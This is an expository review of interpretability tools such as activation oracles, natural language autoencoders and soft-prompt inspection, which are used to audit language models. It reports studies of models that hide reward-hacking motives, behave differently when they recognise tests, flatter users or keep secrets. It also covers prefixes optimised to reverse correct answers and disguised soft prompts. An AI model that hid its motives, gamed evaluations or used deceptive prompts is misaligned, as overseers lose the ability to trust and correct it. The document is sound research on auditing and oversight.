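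The dataset has three versions. In the original, the facts fit what one might guess from the person's name. The shuffled version assigns the same facts to different people, so a name is no longer a clue. The fantasy version uses invented foods, countries and so on. The table gives average accuracy over the six facts.

| Version | Trained reader, with hidden states | Ordinary model, with text only |
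|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

The reader's accuracy nearly disappeared once names stopped being a clue. Even when the target had learned the shuffled facts, the reader's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts more often than the shuffled ones. (The reader's lead in the first row is partly due to its shorter answers, since the researchers counted only the first 20 tokens.)

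Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, training the reader on fantasy facts that the target had never learned. A reader that only reported the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the type of fact. Each type had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses probably account for some of this, but the rest must have come from the reader's own training.

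### How far the reply reaches

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test because the original dataset was not public. They trained four target models on 500 short texts about each of 100 invented people. Each target then processed only the words "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to give facts about the person. For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with a fully trained oracle. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

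Text inversion cannot produce these answers, because the input contains only a name and the oracle's own weights don't link that name to the facts. An oracle could still improve its score by learning to give common answers, such as football for the favourite sport. Karvonen and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, and the right answer was "yes" for half of them. The trained oracles clearly beat the untrained readers on these questions with all four models, which makes it more likely that the oracles extracted information from the hidden states.

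These facts seem to be hard for any method to extract, so a score of 14% is less poor than it looks. In a related test by Li and colleagues, linear probes reached only about 25%. The target models were also unreliable on these facts, answering more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance.

The reply therefore shows that an oracle can extract some information that was never in the text, but not where a given answer came from. Such an oracle may still answer most questions by recovering the text, and its answers would look the same to the person asking. The improvement with more training data also did not appear in Claude, whose oracles all scored about the same regardless of their training data.

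Recalling a fact about a name is also much simpler than answering most questions an auditor would have. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion, and reports three tests in which text inversion could not help and the oracle scored at or near chance. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written any of it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In the second, the target had changed its answer to please the user and then justified it without mentioning the user, and the oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from honest reasoning. In the third, the target was given a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, and the oracle failed to identify what was confusing the target.

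The paper's explanation is that oracles learn to paraphrase the surrounding text because most of their training consists of predicting words near the injected hidden state. Yet adding this kind of training also improved the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues on most tests. It may help because an oracle has to extract information from a vector to recover either a nearby word or a secret one.

So far, reading hidden states has also depended on the target and reader being closely related. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to answer questions from Llama's hidden states, its accuracy averaged about 8%, compared with 64% for a reader made from Llama itself.

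### Wrong answers and awareness of tests

Karvonen and colleagues briefly tried an oracle on the task HIVE was built for. They asked Qwen3-8B for details about the film *Her*, and three of the fourteen details it gave were wrong. The oracle flagged three of the details, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen whether its statements were accurate worked about as well. The researchers say one answer is too little to compare the methods, but they saw no clear advantage over simple prompting and did not pursue the approach.

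Simple prompting cannot settle whether a model thinks it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and asking it about this changes the situation being studied. Its written reasoning is not a reliable guide either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Between Opus 4.5 and the later Opus 4.6, the share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, but the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

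To obtain cases with a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it believed a prompt was a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The sign seemed to depend on what the model believed about its situation, since it appeared in less than 1% of responses when the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation. The researchers then took hidden states from before the sign appeared and asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The oracle's score was the difference between its raw scores for the two replies.

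The table compares several detectors on four sets of prompts. It gives each detector's median AUROC, using hidden states from just before the model began to reason. The Jacobian Lens translates a hidden state into words by estimating the average effect of the later layers.

| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same model without oracle training | 58.0% |
| Activation oracle | 63.2% |
| Linear probe | 66.1% |
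| Jacobian Lens | 71.7% |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these is reliable. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of several versions, chosen by its score on these same prompts. The oracle scored 51.7% on one of the four sets, barely above guessing. It did best on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, with 71.6%. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 97.3%.

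## When a model's answer does not come from the injected evidence

A reader model gives a fluent answer whether or not the injected vector supports it. For the answer to come from the vector, the vector must contain the information, the reader must represent it in its own hidden states, and the reply must state it. Each of these can fail separately. Researchers can probe the target's hidden states to test whether the information is in the vector, and probe the reader's to test whether the reader represents it. The reply alone is weak evidence that the reader used the vector, because the reader may be able to produce the right answer without it. The reader's description of its own evidence is also unreliable. For example, HIVE's verifier cites "hidden evidence" because its training template used that phrase.

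### Vague and invented answers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an earlier version of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released Qwen3 oracles on problems relevant to AI safety. One experiment shows how an oracle can be right without injected evidence. Qwen3 has learned about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the persecution of Falun Gong, but it refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The researchers injected hidden states from such conversations and asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information. The oracle distinguished sensitive subjects from ordinary ones every time. But an ordinary copy of Qwen did about as well from the text of the conversation, and the oracle revealed censored facts more readily when the researchers injected nothing. Like any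 reader made from its target, the oracle shared Qwen's knowledge, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship.

Many answers were too vague to be right or wrong. The researchers asked the oracle 77 questions about the target's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. Claude Opus, acting as judge, classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. More specific answers often had the right theme but the wrong details. For example, when the target was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters in BANANA.

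Another test kept the tokens the same and changed the text before them. It used 54 short passages, such as "No, because it's a", that the target wrote both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact. The hidden states differed because the earlier text did, yet the oracle gave both versions the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported a gap in 59% of the complete problems. The oracle may not have caused all of these errors. If the target had not detected the gap, its hidden states may have contained no information about it.

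Jakkli and colleagues also chose about 2,300 points where the target abandoned a line of reasoning, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. A language model given only the same few tokens as text was right in none of 181 cases, but it was right in 51 when it also had the user's prompt.

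To find out where the correct answers came from, the researchers rewrote the target's earlier reasoning in 15 cases without changing the tokens whose hidden states they injected. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 is 391, using an algebraic identity in the original reasoning and the last digit in the rewritten version. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the injected tokens. The hidden states did affect these answers, but apparently only by revealing text that an auditor would already have.

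The oracle did better when the researchers steered the target with a vector for the concept "pirate", weakly enough that the target's text hardly changed. The oracle detected the change, which a language model reading the text did not. Jakkli and colleagues also warn that they may have underestimated the oracle on arithmetic, where it kept giving the same few numbers. The right number could have ranked high among the replies it did not give, and they did not check this thoroughly.

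### Better questions and fairer scores

Bauer and colleagues showed that information can affect an oracle's scores for possible replies without changing the reply. In a test of whether the target had changed its answer to please the user, the original oracle's yes-or-no replies were right 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 83%. It tended to reply "No" to everything. For example, if its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" is −1 when the target was flattering the user and −3 when it was not, it replies "No" both times and is right once, but the flattering case still gets the higher score.

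Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues largely to this habit. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured an AUROC of only 60% on the task. However, they used ten prompts of each kind, and by a standard approximation, an AUROC from a sample that small could be off by about 25 points in either direction.

Some of the other failures came from giving the oracle too few hidden states. When Bauer and colleagues asked why the target was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the hidden state of the final token and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. An ordinary Qwen3-8B with the full text scored lower than 2.10. The number of false claims also fell roughly in proportion to the number of hidden states the oracle received.

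Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the vagueness and invention to the training questions, which came from Pan and colleagues' data. Those questions are about details of a complicated prompt that the injected hidden states may not contain, so an oracle that must answer anyway learns to guess. For their own data, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. For example, the question might be whether the target is about to reject a method it has just chosen.

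They also released AObench, a set of 11 tests for oracles. One tests whether the oracle's answer changes when it receives identical tokens from different contexts. In others, the oracle must give a secret word, the answer to a sum, or the answer the target would give if someone interrupted it. Guessing gives an overall score of 0. Replacing only the old questions with the new ones raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest improvement from a single change. Replacing only the web text used for context prediction with the target's own reasoning raised it to 0.274. With the full recipe, which also supplied more layers and injected them more strongly, the score was 0.435.

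The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. False claims became more common with the new questions, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle saying more that could be wrong. These claims then declined as the other changes were added. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability "marginal" and report that the oracles often make things up.

A higher AObench score does not show that the hidden states helped. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task with all the preceding text in place of the hidden states, and it performed similarly. They consider this run too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held on every task, an oracle would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text, though the oracle could still show whether a particular hidden state contains a particular fact.

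An auditor can also filter out many invented answers by asking the same question repeatedly. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers about each secret word and kept the result only when at least eight agreed. The filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed. It discarded about three fifths of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. The filter works because the oracle's wrong guesses about these words varied. It would not remove errors that the oracle repeats, such as giving the same number for every sum.

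### Blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on an ordinary model and tested them on copies that had since learned to keep a secret. A real auditor may have no earlier version without the secret and would then have to train the oracle on the suspect model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that this made oracles worse, even though they learned from the same hidden states they had to interpret.

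They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy hides one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Some copies gave helpful hints and others refused to discuss the word. The researchers then trained one oracle on the original model and others on the fine-tuned copies. The oracles had the same questions and training procedure and differed only in which model supplied the hidden states. The table shows results for the copies that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on data from the game.

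| Model used to train the oracle | Exact word found | Exact or closely related word found |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copies hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the copies had learned to keep a secret, which may explain the drop from 94% to 71%. The further drop to 35% is specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva confirmed this with models that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. With copies that refused to discuss their word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

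The researchers then looked inside the oracles to find where the word was lost. When the target had been giving hints, a probe on the oracle's hidden states had over 90% accuracy at identifying which of the five words the target was hiding, compared with 20% for guessing. This was true even for oracles that failed to report the word. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to hidden states near the end of those oracles, the word ranked far down the vocabulary. For a target hiding "leaf", the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the oracle trained on the original model and 8,788 in the one trained on a "leaf" model.

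The probes are weaker evidence than they look because only ten models supplied the hidden states, two for each word, so a probe could succeed by identifying the model instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva got better evidence by removing the oracle's LoRA updates from one range of layers at a time, leaving the others in place. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 did most to restore the word's probability, while removing them from the early layers did not help. Information about the word must therefore have been reaching the oracle, and training had changed how the middle layers passed it on.

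Information can also be lost before that point. When the targets were answering unrelated questions, such as a multiplication, probes on their hidden states could still identify the word at least 98% of the time. Probes on the oracles' hidden states, including those of the oracle trained on the original model, identified it only 50% to 76% of the time. Part of this drop may be because the probes on the oracles had fewer training examples.

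Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, found the same blind spot in other models. They used small OLMo models trained to favor either Italian food or military submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model rarely detected that preference, even in models that acquired it through a different kind of training, but it detected the submarine preference about as well as an oracle trained on an ordinary model. They also repeated the secret-word experiment with Gemma 2 9B and got a similar result.

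They suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. The hidden state for a prompt $x$ is roughly the sum of two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average hidden state and $\delta(x)$ is what the prompt adds. The right answers in training always concern the prompt, so they depend on $\delta(x)$, and the oracle learns to ignore $\mu$. If the model's hidden state always contains a trace of Italian food, that trace is part of $\mu$ and the oracle learns to ignore it too. More generally, the oracle would learn to ignore anything present throughout training but never relevant to an answer. This fits Bersia and Gaintseva's finding that the word is present inside the oracle but missing from the reply.

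If the explanation is right, the problem is worst for behaviour that a model acquired gradually or during its original training, since no clean earlier version of the model exists. Repeated sampling might not expose the problem. Bersia and Gaintseva found that the affected oracles often gave a wrong word with confidence, so ten samples could easily agree on the same wrong word. Both studies used models that had learned one narrow habit very thoroughly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the worst case.

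### Rebuilding a hidden state from its description

One way to check a description of a hidden state is to see whether it contains enough information to rebuild the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made this the training objective. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two models, each made from a copy of the target. The verbaliser $V$ receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and computes a vector. Training makes the expected squared distance between the two vectors as small as possible:

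$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement because a gradient cannot pass through a choice of words. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions, so nobody has to label what the hidden state means.

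The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average hidden state and 1 if it is perfect. If the average has a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor has a squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The systems in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both need a warm start, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read texts and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the descriptions. The warm start alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.

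The verbaliser, unlike an oracle, receives no question, so no question's wording can suggest an answer. This helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

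The descriptions also sometimes indicated that Claude recognised a test when its text did not mention one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, against less than 1% for ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the rate moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered Claude towards treating the situation as a test, and it did not rise in any of the 11 tests they made more realistic. But the rate is not a direct measure of belief. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than Claude's own text did, even at tokens right next to where the text mentioned it.

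In another experiment, AI agents had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on documents about an invented research paper. From them it learned that reward models, which score answers during training, have biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. It had also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

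This result does not show that the motive was in the hidden states, because the verbaliser could have added it from memory. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained the same invented research. The finding is useful to an auditor either way. The verbaliser's mention of the motive is also notable because training an oracle on the suspect model produced the blind spots.

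Editing a description gives more direct evidence that it reflects the hidden state. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the other words, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to Claude's hidden state. When they added it strongly enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the difference between a model with a secret word and its original version, and recovered the word for most of the models tested.

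### What reconstruction establishes

An autoencoder can produce a good reconstruction from a false description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers warm-started one autoencoder normally and another on falsehoods they had asked Claude to write about each text. A judge model then counted how many statements in the descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text.

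| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible statements before reconstruction training | Plausible statements after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt hidden states almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Training for reconstruction also made the normal autoencoder's statements less plausible. A few accurate words may account for most of the reconstruction quality. Even when Claude invented everything else, it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the part of each description about the last token reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

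Training removed statements that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers ended every warm-start description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 updates. Because it was always the same, it gave the reconstructor no information about the text, and it used up space that was limited. But a false statement that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, in which case training doesn't discourage it.

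Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee a description that a person will understand correctly. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that replaces each possible description with a different one and never gives two descriptions the same replacement. It might exchange "cat" and "dog" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser applies this rule after writing and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, the rebuilt vector is the same as before:

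$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = R(z)$$

Every reconstruction score therefore stays the same, but a person would read "dog" where the original description had "cat". The proof shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders do it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in their autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Denamganaï found some private conventions in the released autoencoder for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

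False statements are a more common problem than private codes. In Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, a judge model found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims made by each of four released autoencoders. Yet another judge, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. The descriptions were therefore informative and unreliable at once. (The figure for unsupported claims may overstate the errors, since a true statement about what the model is planning could also lack support in the text.)

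When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count such claims.

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single best guess. Suppose a description rules out every hidden state except (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The best single guess is their average, (0, 0), which is no better than the guess without the description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for this useful information. As an alternative, they propose Flow-NLA, which adds noise to the hidden state and has the reconstructor use the description to remove it. Knowing that only two candidates remain makes the noise easier to remove, so the verbaliser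 gets rewarded.

| Target model | Right continuation, standard training | Right continuation, Flow-NLA | Unsupported claims, standard training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 96.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 96.0% | 95.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the useful information and made fewer unsupported claims, but they were still the majority for every model.

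Reconstruction shows that the description, together with everything the reconstructor has learned, is enough to locate a vector close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* likewise notes that a sentence can identify a hidden state and still describe it wrongly. Like a probe, reconstruction does not show that the target model uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention such as the rabbit experiment.

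Checking one claim at a time helps only a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested the effect of reversing claims and describes cases in which reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes over details, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

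Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. A second language model had to choose the true account after reading either the autoencoder's description or the conversation. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result with a description of some other conversation and 100% is perfect. The descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the conversation scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account referred to, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen.

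In that test the text contained the answer, so the hidden states were unnecessary. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the text alone could not settle. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the hidden state, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a language model recovered little about its effect from them. The language model still did worse than the probe when the descriptions were replaced with an activation oracle's answer or with words from the logit lens.

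## When the injected vector and the text disagree

A reader model usually receives a vector and some text together, and the two may support different answers. HIVE's verifier did worse with randomly chosen hidden states in its prefix than with no prefix, so a bad vector can cause errors on questions the reader could have judged correctly from the text alone. Those vectors were only uninformative, and a harder test is to train a prefix to make a model contradict a text that settles the question.

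### Prefixes that reverse correct answers

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, ran this test with syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P". A program can compute the right answers, assuming every term stands for at least one thing. In one task, the model decided whether an argument was valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In the other, it decided whether the premises and the conclusion were satisfiable, meaning they could all be true together.

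Chen used prompt tuning, placing 8 or 16 trained vectors before the prompt of a frozen model. Some prefixes were trained to change the answer from "valid" to "invalid", and others from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". Even if the model treated the prefix as another premise, the original answer would still be right, because adding a premise cannot make a valid argument invalid or contradictory statements satisfiable. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore anything that came before it.

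Let $A$ be all the training examples that the model answered correctly without a prefix, and $S$ the ones among them whose answers Chen wanted to reverse. If $y_t$ is the target answer and $y_x$ the correct answer to example $x$, the training loss for prefix $P$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\log p(y_t \mid P,x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\log p(y_x \mid P,x)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1. The first term rewards the wrong answer on the examples in $S$, and the second rewards the right answer on every example. Outside $S$, however, the target answer is already the right one. Only 24 of the 256 logical forms are valid, so a prefix that made the model answer "invalid" every time would reverse every targeted answer and do no harm to the others.

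The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the prefixes reversed, averaged over all the trained prefixes. None of the logical forms had appeared in training. A new wording might replace ordinary words with random strings of letters.

| Model | Change | Wording used in training | New wording | Rephrased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 85.4 | 90.3 | 75.8 |
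| Qwen3.6-35B | Valid to invalid | 89.6 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 93.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Valid to invalid | 81.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 40.9 | 39.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Valid to invalid | 60.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |

These rates come from comparing the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Chen also used separate data to pick the most effective prefixes, then let the models write their answers. The selected prefixes reversed 97% to 100% of Qwen3.6's answers, and 93% to 94% of Gemma's on the satisfiability task.

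Vectors without this training had little effect. In the last two tests in the bottom row, random prefixes of the same length and overall size reversed fewer than 1% of Gemma's answers. For Qwen3.6, Chen generated 1,000 random prefixes for each change and kept the 20 that worked best on development data. On the test data, these 20 reversed an average of 2.3% of "unsatisfiable" answers and 13.9% of "valid" ones. Short, irrelevant English phrases reversed none. Shuffling the order of the vectors in a trained prefix preserved much of its effect in Qwen3-8B but removed most of it in Gemma.

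The prefixes seem mainly to have biased the models towards one answer. Chen varied whether A or B stood for "valid", and the effect followed the meaning rather than the letter. Adding a fixed bonus of 2 to Qwen3.6's score for the target answer, with no prefix, reversed 75.0% of "unsatisfiable" answers and 78.3% of "valid" ones. A prefix trained on one task reversed at most 12.1% of Qwen3.6's answers on the other. When Chen trained prefixes to turn "invalid" into "valid" or "satisfiable" into "unsatisfiable", they reversed 25% to 40% of answers in Qwen3.6 and 8% to 18% in Gemma. Part of this drop probably comes from the loss, whose second term now opposes the change on most examples.

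A general preference is what one would expect if a prefix mostly adds a constant bias, as Petrov and colleagues had argued. Chen tested a version of this idea on the answer scores. Let $M_0(x)$ be the score of the target answer minus the score of the original answer without a prefix, and $M_P(x)$ the same difference with one. If the prefix pushes every example equally, then

$$M_P(x) = M_0(x) + b$$

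for some constant $b$. For Gemma, this formula explained about 80% to 84% of the variation in $M_P$. For both Qwen models, it predicted $M_P$ less well than simply using the average, so the size of the push must have varied a great deal between examples.

This kind of bias would be easy to miss in a system that checks answers. Like the oracle that tended to reply "No" to everything, a verifier could give the same verdict on every answer and still have a high AUROC, which measures only how well it ranks answers. An evaluation therefore also has to count how often the verifier gives each verdict.

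Chen also tried to undo the effect inside the model by copying in hidden states from a run without the prefix. At a late layer, copying the states of all the prompt's tokens removed 74% to 82% of the change in the answer scores, but copying only the syllogism's states removed none of it. The prefix apparently changed how the model processed the prompt as a whole.

The exact rates are uncertain because each test used only six logical forms of the targeted kind. When Chen divided the forms differently, the share of "valid" answers reversed in Gemma rose from 60.9% to between 90.6% and 99.0%. Chen also optimised these vectors to cause errors, so the results show how far a prefix can mislead a model but don't measure how often honest evidence from hidden states would. Earlier work that Chen cites found that optimised vectors can also weaken a model's safety training.

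### Reading a prefix as words

Someone who received a prefix from another developer might want to inspect it before using it. The simplest method is to find, for each vector, the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with it. But very different vectors can match the same word. If the embedding of "good" is (1, 0) and that of "bad" is (0, 1), then (3, 1) and (3, −5) both match "good", although the layers above may process them quite differently.

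Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that one can train a soft prompt to do one task while its nearest words describe another. They added a penalty to the usual loss $\ell$:

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $p$ is the soft prompt, $E(t)$ holds the embeddings of a chosen text $t$, and $L$ is the number of vectors. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the prompt closer to the text. The experiments used 62 texts, 32 of them instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 of them random sentences. The table gives average results for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks. Word overlap is an F1 score between the chosen text and the words nearest to the trained vectors.

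| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Opinion or fact | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, but its nearest words exactly matched a line of computer code. Training prompts to match a true description of their task led to an average relative loss of accuracy of 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for unrelated texts.

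The disguise reduced accuracy less in larger models. On the two-class film reviews, the drop in accuracy was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deeper networks can turn small differences between input vectors into large differences in behaviour. They warn that a company could sell a prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority even though its nearest words look harmless.

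A better method is to let the model process the vectors first. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) adapted Patchscopes into a method called InSPEcT. They wrote a second prompt with a few example task descriptions followed by placeholders. They then copied a soft prompt's hidden states into the placeholders, and the model continued with its own task description. For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, LLaMA2-7B-Chat wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

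The best descriptions named every class and closely matched reference descriptions. Descriptions generally improved with the soft prompt's accuracy and length. They could also help find faults in the prompts. For example, many descriptions for the five-class film reviews mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and the corresponding prompts often confused "great" with "good" and "terrible" with "bad".

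Ramati and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that the prompts had learned from SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges how two sentences are related. Some words in SNLI happen to occur more often with one label. The model tended to choose that label too often when a description contained these words, but its average bias was close to zero otherwise.

However, a description can be accurate without capturing everything the vectors do. When Ramati and colleagues used some descriptions as ordinary written prompts, accuracy fell from the soft prompt's 95% to 8.4% for news topics, from 90% to 75% for film reviews, and from 96% to 62% for separating opinion from fact. They trained all their soft prompts in the standard way, so it is unknown whether InSPEcT would expose a prompt that someone had deliberately disguised.

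Training can also make a soft prompt easier to describe. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) trained four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B behave as if it had received a known instruction, such as "Be concise." One version put the vectors before the user's message, as is usual. The other used them to fill the blank in short sentences such as "Be ___." and "You should ___." The first closed 97% of the gap between the model's ordinary predictions and those it made with the written instruction, and the second closed 99%.

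The difference appeared when the researcher asked the model what the vectors meant. Its answers included "Rewrite" for the usual version, while for the framed version it answered "Be concise." A second pair of prompts made the model reply in Spanish. The model described the usual version in Spanish without stating the instruction, but for the framed version it wrote "Please respond in Spanish."

The frame also made the hidden states more like those of ordinary text. At layer 17, the written instruction to be concise activated 532 features of a sparse autoencoder. The usual soft prompt activated 5 of these and the framed one activated 36, still too few to reproduce the model's normal representation of the instruction.

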